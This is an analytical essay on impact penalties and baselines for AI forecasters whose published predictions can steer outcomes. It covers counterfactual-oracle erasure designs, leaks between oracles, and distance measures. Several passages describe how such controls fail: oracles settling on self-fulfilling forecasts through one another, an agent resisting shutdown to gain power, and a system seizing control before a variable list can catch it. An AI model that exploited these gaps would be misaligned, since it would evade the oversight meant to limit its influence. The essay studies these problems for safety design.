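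An agent that used the full penalty and planned ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld passed all five tests. A version that learned without a model failed only the off-switch test. Relative reachability failed that test and one other. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five if it used their baseline and also counted gains. If so, those two choices matter more than whether the penalty is based on states or goals.

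The random reward functions worked surprisingly well. The agents used 30 by default, but five were enough. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later got good results from a single random function in SafeLife, a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020).

But the penalty can also apply to completing the task. Reaching the goal square ends the episode, so the agent can no longer do anything else. If λ is above 1, the penalty for that loss outweighs the reward for finishing, so the agent never finishes.

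### Penalties for language-model agents

Language-model agents act through email, calendars and other software, where nobody can list all the states or compute the best attainable reward for each goal. Most 2026 work on these agents' side effects seems to use other methods.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks each change an agent makes against a list of changes the user authorised. Any change not on the list counts as collateral damage, apart from a few minor bookkeeping changes. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted 201 office tasks. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. For instance, when a user asked for an email to be forwarded and two emails fitted the description, models often sent one without asking. Telling three of the models to confirm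 before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Some researchers have kept parts of the older approach. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard that blocks software calls whose effects are hard to reverse, which is similar to reachability. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the agent's attainable rewards with scores from other evaluators, such as weaker models. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool calls early in training may lead agents to avoid tools altogether. Those penalties apply to the calls, not to changes in the world, but the failure resembles what happens when μ is too large.

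An authorisation list would not help the newspaper choose between its forecasts. Publishing a forecast is the one change the editor asked for, so the list would allow both 10% and 90%. The newspaper still needs some measure of what happens after each is published.

### From actions to forecasts

The parts of a side-effect penalty correspond to the parts of the minimal-influence rule as follows.

| Side-effect penalty | Minimal-influence rule |
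|---|---|
| The agent's action | Publishing the forecast p |
| Task reward, u | Accuracy, f(p) = p |
| World with the AI off, or the agent doing nothing | World with no forecast |
| Penalty, R | Distance between the world after publication and the baseline |
| Weight, μ | None, because influence only breaks ties |

The largest difference is that the definition has no weight μ on influence. An agent with a penalty gives up some task reward to reduce its impact, while the newspaper gives up no accuracy and considers influence only when several forecasts are accurate. There is therefore no μ to tune, though rounding still requires a tolerance. But the definition also loses the protection that Armstrong and Levinstein got from limiting u, because under the minimal-influence rule even a small gain in accuracy outweighs any amount of influence.

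Using the penalty only to break ties would often fail in the gridworlds. In the box example, the agent loses a point for each move, so the safe route earns slightly less than the short one. With no tie to break, the agent would take the short route and push the box into the corner. The agents in the gridworld experiments were trading reward against impact, so their results give little direct support to the minimal-influence rule.

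One gridworld is closer to the newspaper's situation, because the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt. A tie-break with a suitable baseline would be enough to make the agent leave the sushi on the belt. Forecasts can be tied in the same way, as 10%, 60% and 90% are in the bank example.

Measuring abilities adds little if the forecaster publishes once and then stops. With no further actions to take, its best chance of reaching a state is simply the chance that the state comes about. Before publication, the chances of a run and of no run are b and 1 − b. Afterwards they are f(p) and 1 − f(p). One of the two outcomes has become less likely by |f(p) − b| and the other more likely by the same amount. Relative reachability counts only the loss and averages over the two outcomes, which gives

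d = ½|f(p) − b|.

This is half the influence as the simplest version of the rule defines it, so both rank the forecasts the same way. Attainable utility preservation also gives this ranking. If an extra reward function gives x for a run and y for no run, publishing the forecast changes its expected value by |x − y| × |f(p) − b|. With three or more outcomes, the measures can rank forecasts differently.

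A forecaster that publishes every day keeps some ability to influence its readers, because those who come to trust it will react more strongly to its next forecast. Attainable utility preservation would penalise that growth in trust, even if the forecaster earned it by being right.

Little research applies such penalties to systems that only answer questions. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, lists as an open question whether an oracle or a language model could get around an impact measure.

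### The objection that influence is the purpose

A robot can cross a room without the side effect of breaking a vase. But a forecaster that only publishes forecasts can affect the world only by changing what readers believe, which is the reason for publishing. If a flood warning persuades a town to evacuate, it greatly affects how many people drown. A rule that penalizes this influence seems to work against the purpose of forecasting.

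Side-effect penalties in general face a version of this objection. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The system may choose a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases more of a harmless gas. The penalty would also discourage it from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so at no cost. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a distance measure must include some judgement about which changes are good, and that nobody knows how to specify that judgement well.

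Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extend the idea of side effects to beliefs. They note that even true beliefs can do harm. If a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open during a pandemic, he may go there and get infected. But they add that keeping people's beliefs stable may be undesirable if the world is changing.

In the bank example, a newspaper that tried to disturb beliefs as little as possible could make a run much more likely. Suppose that without a forecast, readers think the chance of a run is 38% and act just as they would if the newspaper had announced that figure. The reaction function then makes the true chance 33.2%. The self-consistent forecast closest to that outcome is 10%, which is 23.2 points away, compared with 26.8 for 60%. But 60% is closer to what readers already believe, at 22 points compared with 28,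 so the newspaper would announce 60% and the chance of a run would rise to that level.

Klassen and colleagues propose instead that the AI system's reward include how well people can be expected to do afterwards, given what they have seen. In one experiment in a simulated kitchen, a robot that ignored its effect on people's beliefs left a cupboard open, and the next person to come in saw some food, ate it and fell ill because it had expired. With the modified reward, the robot closed the cupboard. This worked because the person could not tell that the food had expired, but the robot protected them by hiding something true. A newspaper that followed this approach would choose what to tell readers according to its own view of what is good for them. That would give the forecaster back the discretion that the minimal-influence rule is meant to remove.

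### A forecast that gives readers more options

A measure could instead be based on what readers are able to do after publication. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to agents that share a space with people. It measures how well those people can pursue their own goals. One version of the method lowers the agent's reward if they end up worse off than they started, but doesn't raise it if they end up better off.

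Suppose a local newspaper wants to forecast whether a new night bus will survive its trial year. Residents buy season tickets if they expect the bus to last, so forecasts of 20%, 70% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Without a forecast, the bus has a 40% chance of surviving. If the bus survives, residents can take night jobs across the river, and anyone who doesn't want to use it can ignore it.

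A forecast of 20% makes residents 20 points less likely to have this option. Forecasts of 70% and 90% make them 30 and 50 points more likely to have it. A measure that counts only losses gives the three forecasts penalties of 20, 0 and 0. A measure that also counts gains, as attainable utility preservation does, gives them penalties of 20, 30 and 50. The newspaper would then publish 20%, which is also the minimal-influence forecast, and the bus would probably close.

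Turner and colleagues counted gains because an agent might increase its own power by resisting shutdown. That reason doesn't apply to residents who can get to work more easily, so it is hard to see why the newspaper should avoid giving them a bus.

Counting only losses has its own problem, because 70% and 90% are now tied and the forecaster can choose either. In general, a forecast could have any amount of influence without a penalty as long as nobody's options got worse. Usually, though, someone's options do get worse. For example, a taxi driver who relies on night customers loses income if the bus survives, so the newspaper would have to decide how to weigh the driver's loss against the residents' loss if the bus closes.

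### The reply that a tie-break removes only unnecessary influence

A defender of the minimal-influence rule can reply that it never removes influence that accuracy requires. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% without a forecast, and every accurate forecast moves it by at least 10 points. The rule allows that 10-point change. A flood warning is usually the only accurate forecast, because publishing it does not affect the river. The town therefore gets the warning, even though the evacuation counts as influence.

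This is a good answer to the objection that the rule suppresses information, provided that the answer format is fixed and silence is not an option. It is weaker when readers would prefer one of the more influential forecasts. If the baseline chance of a bank run is 40%, the rule selects a forecast of 60% over one of 10%, because the first would move the chance by 20 points and the second by 30. Both forecasts would be accurate, but depositors would presumably prefer the 10% forecast.

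The defender could answer that a forecaster should not decide which outcomes are good. Naiff and Goel offer some support for this, suggesting that people may agree more readily on how much an event changes the world than on whether the change is good. That seems plausible for an election forecast, but less so for a forecast of a bank run, which almost nobody wants.

Developers who do agree on what they want could exempt it from the penalty, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest. In one of their examples, an AI system recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the baseline is a random recommendation. R compares only worlds in which the recommended stock outperforms all the others, as a random pick would one time in a thousand. R therefore doesn't penalize the system for making that success far more likely, but still penalizes any other changes it makes.

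A newspaper could similarly exempt any fall in the chance of a run from the penalty. With a baseline of 40%, the 60% forecast would have a penalty and the 10% forecast would not, so the newspaper would publish 10%. With a baseline of 70%, both forecasts would lower the chance of a run, so neither would have a penalty. The newspaper would need a second criterion to choose between them, such as the lower chance of a run. In both cases the result would depend on the developers' view that runs are bad.

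## Influence compared with what?

A newspaper that follows the minimal-influence rule needs to know how likely a bank run would be in the baseline case. The examples so far have used an assumed figure, usually for the case where the newspaper publishes nothing. Other baselines are reasonable, and they can lead to different forecasts for the same bank on the same day.

Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast of the chance of a run on the bank every Monday, and last Monday's was 80%. This week, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. The table gives five possible baselines. For last week's forecast and the base rate, the chance of a run comes from the usual reaction function, assuming that readers react to those figures as they would to a new forecast. The chances for the other three baselines are hypothetical.

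| Baseline | Situation taken as normal | Chance of a run | Minimal-influence forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | Readers expect a figure and find none | 45% | 60% |
| Erased forecast | Readers know that a random device sometimes hides the figure | 30% | 10% |
| Last published forecast | Last Monday's 80% stays on the website | 82.1% | 90% |
| Base-rate forecast | The newspaper prints the average for all banks, 5% | 8.5% | 10% |
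| No predictor | Nobody forecasts bank runs or ever has | 70% | 60% |

Each of the three accurate forecasts has the least influence under at least one baseline, so a forecaster that could choose the baseline could pick any of the three. Developers therefore have to fix the baseline in advance, as they do the answer format.

### Publishing nothing

Silence can be a poor baseline for measuring influence, because readers who expect a forecast may take its absence as bad news. Suppose the Monday forecast is alarming one week in twenty. The editor withholds half of the alarming forecasts, and 2% of the others for unrelated reasons. A reader who finds no forecast should then put the chance that it was alarming at about 57%, up from 5%.

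Heitzig makes a similar point formally by treating a refusal to answer as one more possible output, with its own effect on the outcome. Abstaining may also lead to other actions. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, which measures excess harm relative to abstention, it can trigger a fallback policy.

Doing nothing can be dangerous too. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system driving on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the baseline on a winding road is a crash, the system is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, a grid operator who relies on a daily demand forecast might face a 50% chance of a blackout without it. A forecast that led to a 45% chance would then have an influence of only five percentage points, even if a different accurate forecast would have made a blackout very unlikely.

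### Armstrong's erasure design

If forecasts are withheld at random and readers know this, they can't infer anything about a forecast's content from its absence. In the example above, if 2% of all forecasts were withheld at random, the chance that a missing forecast was alarming would still be 5%.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an oracle built around this idea. An operator asks about something a machine can check later, such as a share price in three months. Before anyone can read the oracle's answer, a random device hides it with some small probability. The paper calls this event an erasure.

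If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since only erased answers can earn a reward, the oracle does best by giving the expected outcome in a world where nobody reads its answer. In that world the answer can't affect the outcome, so the scoring rule rewards honesty as usual.

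*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post that restates the design in machine-learning terms, stresses that the random choice of whether to hide the answer comes after the oracle gives it. An oracle that can't predict the choice can't behave differently when its answer will be hidden. Whoever records the outcome may see the question but must not be influenced by the answer. An editor who knew the hidden figure, for instance, might let it affect whether they count a queue outside the bank as a run.

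Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies with unpublished profits from 0 to 25. When people could read the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on episodes in which the forecast was erased before anyone read it. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in episodes in which the forecast was published. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that figure raises the profit to 7.8.

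The only self-consistent forecast for this company is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A minimal-influence forecaster would publish 10.5 and use the erased-world figure of 6 only as the baseline. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle follows a different rule and reports 6.

A forecaster can predict the outcome twice, first assuming that the device will hide its answer and then assuming that people will read it. The gap between the two predictions is the forecast's influence, and it can be used to gauge manipulation. The gap is 4.5 for the company. For the bank's three accurate forecasts, it is 20, 30 and 60 points if the chance of a run is 30% when the answer is hidden.

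A large gap does not prove manipulation. The company has only one accurate forecast, so even an honest forecaster could not avoid the gap of 4.5. A newspaper that announced a 90% chance of a run would be more suspect, because it would move the outcome 40 points further than accuracy required.

### Limits of the design

Erasure works only for outcomes that someone will observe even if nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure.

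Hiding forecasts also has drawbacks. A newspaper that hides one daily figure in a hundred loses the use of those figures and still gets fewer than four days a year to learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that doesn't actually hide any forecasts. The oracle predicts what would happen in an imagined world where people always see a blank screen. It never observes how people react to a blank screen, so it has to learn from other data. The paper suggests using occasions when people received an answer to a different question that told them nothing about the current one.

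Heitzig has a more basic objection to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. Someone who reads the answer knows that this condition is false, so if beliefs affect the outcome, the answer describes the wrong world. This is a good reason not to treat the erased-world figure as a forecast. The objection matters less for a baseline, which has to be the same for every candidate forecast but doesn't have to come true.

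### How hidden forecasts leak

An erased forecast gives a clean baseline only if readers see no substitute. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers who studied oracles in the SERI MATS mentoring programme, doubt that operators would follow this warning. People want answers to all their questions, so they would probably ask again, perhaps in different words. The second forecast would then affect the outcome recorded for the erased one. The imagined blank screen has the same weakness if people in the imagined world would routinely turn to another oracle.

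A small leak can change which forecast the newspaper selects. With a clean baseline of 30%, it publishes 10%. Suppose that after a fraction q of erasures, the editor asks again and publishes an answer of 90%, which comes true. The recorded baseline is then 0.3 + 0.6q. Once q exceeds one in twelve, the baseline passes 35% and the newspaper selects 60%, and once q exceeds three quarters, it selects 90%.

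Other forecasters cause a similar leak even if each is asked only once. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes its own answer is hidden but expects people to read the other's. Rubi and Johannes argue that the two oracles settle only on forecasts that come true when published, which is the outcome erasure was meant to avoid.

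In the bank example, suppose the readers of two newspapers react to whichever forecast they can find. If both newspapers publish 90%, hiding one forecast changes nothing, because readers still see the other. Each newspaper therefore records a baseline of 90% and concludes that its forecast has no influence. The same would happen if both published 10% or both 60%.

According to a comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the problem arises because forecasters don't use the same random numbers. If they did, all their forecasts on a question would disappear together. Sharing random numbers could work for a few cooperating companies, but bank analysts would still make forecasts and people would still spread rumours.

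### Old forecasts and base rates

The newspaper could compare each new forecast with leaving last Monday's on the website, instead of with publishing nothing. This avoids a suspicious gap and is close to what readers are used to, but it treats the newspaper's past influence as normal. If last week's forecast was 80%, leaving it up would make the chance of a run 82.1%, so the newspaper would select 90%. If last week's forecast was 20%, leaving it up would make the chance 15.8%, so the newspaper would select 10%. A mistake one week can therefore determine which accurate forecast the newspaper publishes the next.

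A simple base rate does not depend on the newspaper's earlier forecasts. Rubi and Johannes suggest imagining a world where a simpler oracle, with a fixed set of probabilities, replaces the real one. People in that world still have a forecast, so they have less reason to look for another, and their world stays close to ours.

The difficulty is choosing the base rate. If 5% of all banks suffer a run, publishing that figure makes this bank's chance of a run 8.5%, and the newspaper selects 10%. But if half the banks in similar trouble suffer a run, publishing 50% makes the chance 47.6%, and the newspaper selects 60%. Rubi and Johannes warn that the replacement would be a risk if the real oracle could influence how it worked. There would be a similar risk if the newspaper could choose which banks count as similar.

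A base-rate forecast also has effects. In the example, publishing 5% calms depositors so much that the chance of a run falls well below 30%, its value in the erased world. Comparing a new forecast with this baseline measures how much more or less it reassures depositors than the 5% forecast does.

### A world without predictors

In a world without a particular oracle, people would still want its answers, and Rubi and Johannes expect them to build another. An oracle asked about that world would then have to predict the replacement's answer, and the replacement might face the same problem. The chain could end in a self-fulfilling forecast.

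Ruling out all oracles would stop this, but that world would be very different from ours. Rubi and Johannes point out that a world without AI systems might still produce useful research on AI alignment, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. "Predictor" is also hard to define. Automated trading systems make predictions, and investors can inflate a bubble without any machine.

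Nobody knows how to train an oracle for such a world, because it provides no outcomes to check predictions against. Training may therefore favour an imagined world that is easy to predict over a realistic one.

Lindner and colleagues note that never deploying a system differs from deploying it and having it do nothing, because its presence alone can have effects. The bank may keep extra cash because it knows the newspaper will publish a forecast on Monday. This could explain why the table gives a 30% chance of a run after an erasure but 70% in a world where nobody forecasts runs. With the second baseline, a forecast of 10% would have an influence of 60 points, even though 40 of them came from the bank's precautions before the newspaper published anything.

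### Interference

The choice of baseline can cause two more problems, both identified in research on side-effect penalties. One is interference, or preventing a change that would have happened anyway. It arises when the baseline is the world's starting state.

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines in the sushi gridworld, where a customer will eat the dish unless the agent takes it off the belt. When relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalties measured change from the starting state, agents removed the sushi, because eaten sushi counted as a change. When the same penalties measured change from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, agents behaved nearly ideally, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

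A forecaster can interfere in the same way. Suppose a challenger begins an election campaign with a 20% chance of winning. After several good months, the chance would be 70% without a forecast, and forecasts of 25% and 75% would each be accurate if published. A newspaper that used the start of the campaign as its baseline would publish 25% and undo most of the challenger's progress. It would publish 75% if it instead compared each forecast's effect with publishing nothing today.

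### Offsetting

The other problem is offsetting, where a system undoes the useful effects of something it did earlier. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. When the baseline is a world in which the agent never acts, the vase breaks in that world, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. Under several penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

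A newspaper could do the same to its readers. Suppose it forecast a 10% chance of a bank run last week, which calmed depositors, and the chance will stay at 10% if it publishes nothing more. If it had never published a forecast, rumours would have raised the chance to 80% by now. The accurate forecasts are still 10%, 60% and 90%. Of these, 90% is closest to 80%, so it has the least influence compared with the world where the newspaper never published. The newspaper would therefore publish 90% and restart the panic.

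Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by resetting the baseline at every step to the world in which the agent acted as it did until now and then does nothing. With this baseline, none of the penalties they tested led the agent to put the vase back. The newspaper would now compare its options with the 10% chance that its earlier forecast produced, and would publish 10% again.

But some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it behind it, since the wind might otherwise knock over a vase. With a reset baseline that looks ahead, the agent is penalized for the predicted damage to the vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it.

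For the newspaper, the equivalent is correcting a mistake. Suppose the chance of a run would have been 20% if the newspaper had published nothing, but a misprint announced 90% and alarmed depositors, raising the chance to 85%. A fixed baseline stays at 20% and selects a forecast of 10%, which repairs the damage. A reset baseline starts from 85% and selects 90%, which confirms the misprint.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that offsetting is useful when it reverses a step taken along the way, such as opening a door, and harmful when it reverses the result the task was meant to achieve, such as saving the vase. This distinction doesn't help much with forecasts, because the newspaper's task is to be accurate, and neither calming nor alarming depositors is part of that task. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that designers need a new baseline.

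### Twenty small steps

Resetting the baseline also allows small effects to add up. Suppose a newspaper publishes a weekly forecast of the chance that a city will approve a tram line. Without any forecasts, the chance would stay at 40%. After each forecast, the chance stays at the published level until the next one. Each week there are two accurate forecasts, one of them a percentage point above the current level and the other two points below it.

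If the baseline resets every week, the newspaper always chooses the forecast one point above it. If the baseline stays fixed at 40%, the newspaper chooses whichever forecast is closer to 40%.

| Week | Forecast with weekly reset | Influence compared with last week | Influence compared with never publishing | Forecast with fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1 point | 1 point | 41% |
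| 2 | 42% | 1 point | 2 points | 39% |
| 3 | 43% | 1 point | 3 points | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 1 point | 10 points | 41% |
| 20 | 60% | 1 point | 20 points | 39% |

Twenty forecasts that each look negligible together turn a probable rejection into a probable approval. A limit of two points per forecast would not block any of them. With the fixed baseline, the forecast stays within a point of 40%.

The drift is this large only because every forecast moves the chance in the same direction. If each forecast were equally likely to raise or lower the chance by one point, the chance would typically be about 4.5 points from 40% after twenty weeks. Adding up the weekly influences would not distinguish steady drift from movement back and forth. The total is 20 points with the weekly reset and 27 with the fixed baseline, even though the chance ends only one point from where it began under the fixed baseline.

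A reset baseline can also miss delayed effects. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the agent's action. Similarly, a forecast might lead a lender to refuse the bank a new loan three months later. If the newspaper checked only the first week, it would find no effect, and by the time the existing loan ended, it would treat the refusal as part of the baseline.

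The remedy is to predict how events would unfold with and without the latest forecast, assuming the forecaster does nothing more. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later time and give less weight to effects further in the future.

This catches the delayed effects of each forecast but does not stop the drift in the tram example, where every forecast adds only one point to the one before. A newspaper would need a fixed baseline to detect that drift. The erasure design does not provide one, because hiding a single week's forecast shows what happens when readers have already seen the earlier ones. To learn what would have happened without any forecasts, the newspaper would have to choose some tram projects at random and never publish a figure for them. It would still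 have to assume that its forecasts for other projects did not affect these projects.

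## Which distance measure does it need?

The bank-run examples so far have used the absolute difference between two probabilities. Suppose the chance of a run is 34% without a forecast. A forecast of 10% moves that chance by 24 points and a forecast of 60% moves it by 26, so this measure selects 10%. But Kullback-Leibler divergence, another standard measure, selects 60%. Developers therefore have to fix the distance measure in advance, as they do the baseline and the answer format. They also have to decide which features of the world it covers and how much each one counts.

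In *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, Gibbs and Su (2002) review ten ways to compare probability distributions. They show that a sequence of distributions can approach its limit quickly under one measure and slowly, or not at all, under another. They suggest looking for a measure whose meaning fits the problem.

### Five distances

Suppose the watched variables can turn out in several ways. Outcome i has probability b_i without a forecast and q_i after publication.

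Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

½ × Σ|q_i − b_i|.

Total variation equals the largest change in the probability of any event, where an event can be any group of outcomes. Gibbs and Su also give an equivalent definition. If we pair worlds with a forecast and worlds without one so that the outcomes match as often as possible, total variation is the share of pairs that still differ. With a baseline of 34%, a forecast of 60% therefore changes whether a run happens in at least 26 cases out of 100.

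Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses total variation to define the power of an AI system that only gives advice. That power is the furthest the system could move a person's future actions and circumstances from what they would have been without it.

Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) depends on ratios of probabilities. The divergence of the published world from the baseline is

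Σ q_i × ln(q_i / b_i),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence of the baseline from the published world swaps q and b, and usually gives a different number.

KL divergence measures how easily an observer could detect the forecast's effect. Suppose someone learns which banks suffered runs but not whether the newspaper published forecasts. On average, they would need to see about 16 similar banks before the evidence favored publication by ten to one if the newspaper had forecast 60% for each bank, and about 15 if it had forecast 10%. Armstrong and Levinstein use the same ratio in one of their measures, which is based on how much data would reveal that an AI system had been running.

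Wasserstein distance treats probability as earth that has to be moved. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For a numerical outcome, such as the amount of money withdrawn, it equals

∫ |Q(x) − B(x)| dx,

where Q(x) and B(x) are the chances that the outcome is at most x, with and without the forecast. Unlike total variation, it requires a distance between every pair of outcomes.

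Armstrong and Levinstein divide possible worlds into cells and suggest using the largest change in any one cell's probability:

max |q_i − b_i|.

With two or three outcomes this equals total variation, but with four or more it can be smaller.

The difference in log-odds applies to a single event with probability q after publication and b without a forecast:

|ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(b / (1 − b))|.

This measure gives great weight to changes in the probability of rare events. A rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to about 53%. Bengio and colleagues use the log-odds scale in their check on harmful predictions, but that check blocks only increases in the chance of harm.

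### One baseline, two answers

The table applies these measures to the bank with a baseline of 34%. For the Wasserstein distance, it sets the distance between a run and no run at 1.

| Measure | Influence of 0.1 | Influence of 0.6 | Influence of 0.9 | Selected forecast | Baselines that select 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, Wasserstein, largest single-cell difference | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.350 to 0.750 |
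| KL divergence of published world from baseline | 0.157 | 0.140 | 0.687 | 0.6 | 0.333 to 0.761 |
| KL divergence of baseline from published world | 0.211 | 0.137 | 0.914 | 0.6 | 0.312 to 0.774 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.53 | 1.07 | 2.86 | 0.6 | 0.290 to 0.786 |

The measures disagree because a fall from 34% to 10% is smaller in percentage points than a rise to 60%, but larger in relative terms. The fall divides the odds of a run by 4.6, while the rise multiplies them by 2.9.

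Neither view is clearly right. A depositor who wants to know how many extra runs the newspaper will cause should measure the change in percentage points, while an insurer that charges premiums in proportion to risk may care more about ratios.

The measures all select the same forecast unless the baseline is between 29% and 35% or between 75% and about 79%. These ranges together make up less than a tenth of all possible baselines. Outside them, an error in estimating the baseline is more likely to change the forecast than the choice of measure is.

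All five distances give the same answer whether the newspaper forecasts the chance of a run or the chance of no run. Some simple alternatives do not, such as the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the forecast event. With a baseline of 34%, a forecast of 60% changes the chance of a run by a smaller factor than a forecast of 10% does, but the 10% forecast changes the chance of no run by a smaller factor. With this ratio, the published forecast would depend on how the editor worded the question.

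Heitzig's proposal needs no distance measure. Its oracle reports the smallest set of probabilities that passes a consistency test, where "smallest" means that every other set that passes contains it. The answer doesn't depend on how far apart two probabilities are, and swapping "run" and "no run" doesn't affect it. However, readers may get a range of probabilities instead of one.

### When some outcomes are worse than others

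A newspaper can ignore how different the outcomes are from each other when there are only two, but this matters a lot when there are more. Suppose the newspaper forecasts what share of the bank's deposits customers will withdraw this week, and two forecasts would each be accurate if published.

| | Chance of 5% withdrawn | Chance of 10% withdrawn | Chance of 80% withdrawn | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
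|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Forecast A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.30 | 1.5% of deposits |
| Forecast B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.10 | 7.5% of deposits |

Forecast A makes moderate withdrawals more likely, and forecast B doubles the chance of a disaster. Total variation selects B because B moves less probability. KL divergence and the largest single-cell difference also select B. Wasserstein distance selects A instead, because B moves probability much further.

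Oberman accepts this as a weakness of total variation, which gives the same value to a small displacement and a catastrophic one if both move the same amount of probability. Oberman keeps the measure anyway, partly because a Wasserstein distance would need a distance between states of the world, which the model does not include. Withdrawals can be compared in money, but it is harder to say how far a bank run is from a lawsuit or a lost election.

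Total variation also limits how much anyone can gain or lose. If the best and worst outcomes for a depositor differ in value by 1,000, a forecast with a total variation distance of 0.1 changes the depositor's expected value by at most 100, whatever the depositor cares about. KL divergence gives a looser limit, because total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence.

Wasserstein distance gives such a limit only for people whose stakes change gradually with the outcome. Suppose a bank fails if withdrawals reach 20% of deposits, and publishing the forecast raises them from exactly 19% to exactly 21%. The Wasserstein distance is only two percent of deposits, but publication has caused the bank to fail. Total variation is 1, its maximum, as it would be for any change from one certain outcome to another, including a harmless one from 5% to 7%.

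Researchers who study how predictive models change their own data face the same trade-off. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) notes that results based on Wasserstein distance assume that the model's loss changes gradually with the data, which can be hard to check. Requiring instead that the data change little in total variation is a slightly stronger condition, but it removes the need for the assumption about the loss.

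Choosing a distance therefore partly means choosing whose interests to protect. Total variation is the largest possible change in expected value for anyone whose stakes run from 0 to 1. Wasserstein distance is the largest change for anyone whose stakes vary by at most one unit per unit of distance between outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest choosing the interests directly, by penalizing the largest change in expected value across a set of utility functions that covers roughly everything people care about. They propose that the AI system or another very capable one might select the set, though a forecaster that did so would regain some discretion.

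### Why exact states of the world will not work

A distance over exact physical states would not help the newspaper choose among the three forecasts. If it prints "10%", the ink on the page differs from the ink in every world where it prints no forecast, so no exact state is possible both with and without the forecast. Total variation is therefore 1 and KL divergence is infinite for all three forecasts. The largest single-cell difference is close to zero for all three, because each exact state has a tiny probability with or without the forecast.

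Armstrong and Levinstein solve this by coarse-graining. They choose a list of variables and put two worlds in the same cell if every variable has the same value in both. They must first sort the values of continuous variables, such as air pressure, into bins. They then measure distance by comparing the probabilities of cells.

Their list is deliberately long and varied. It might include the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotation speed of Io, one of Jupiter's moons. They hope the list is long enough that an AI system could not gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. A system that already controlled the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the aim is to catch it before it gains that much control.

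Nobody has to measure all these variables, because the AI system only estimates their probabilities. The definitions can also be crude. For example, the closing figure of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, even though that wire would carry noise in a world without the exchange.

But the list must leave out anything tied too closely to whether the system is running. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI system's own electricity use but would allow the county's, if the system's share is small compared with the normal variation in county use. The newspaper would exclude its own front page and probably its sales that day.

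A long list of variables suits a system that might seize power, but most of them are irrelevant to a bank forecast. No accurate forecast of a bank run is likely to affect the rotation of Io, so that variable can't help rank the candidate forecasts. A newspaper would do better to use a varied set of features that a forecast could plausibly change, such as withdrawals at other banks, lending to local firms and the bank's share price.

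The largest single-cell difference also works poorly for long lists of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables create more than a billion cells. Suppose there are only 1,000 equally likely cells, and a forecast makes half of them impossible and doubles the chance of the rest. Total variation is 0.5, but the largest single-cell difference is 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein say softer versions of their formula could also work, and total variation is a natural candidate.

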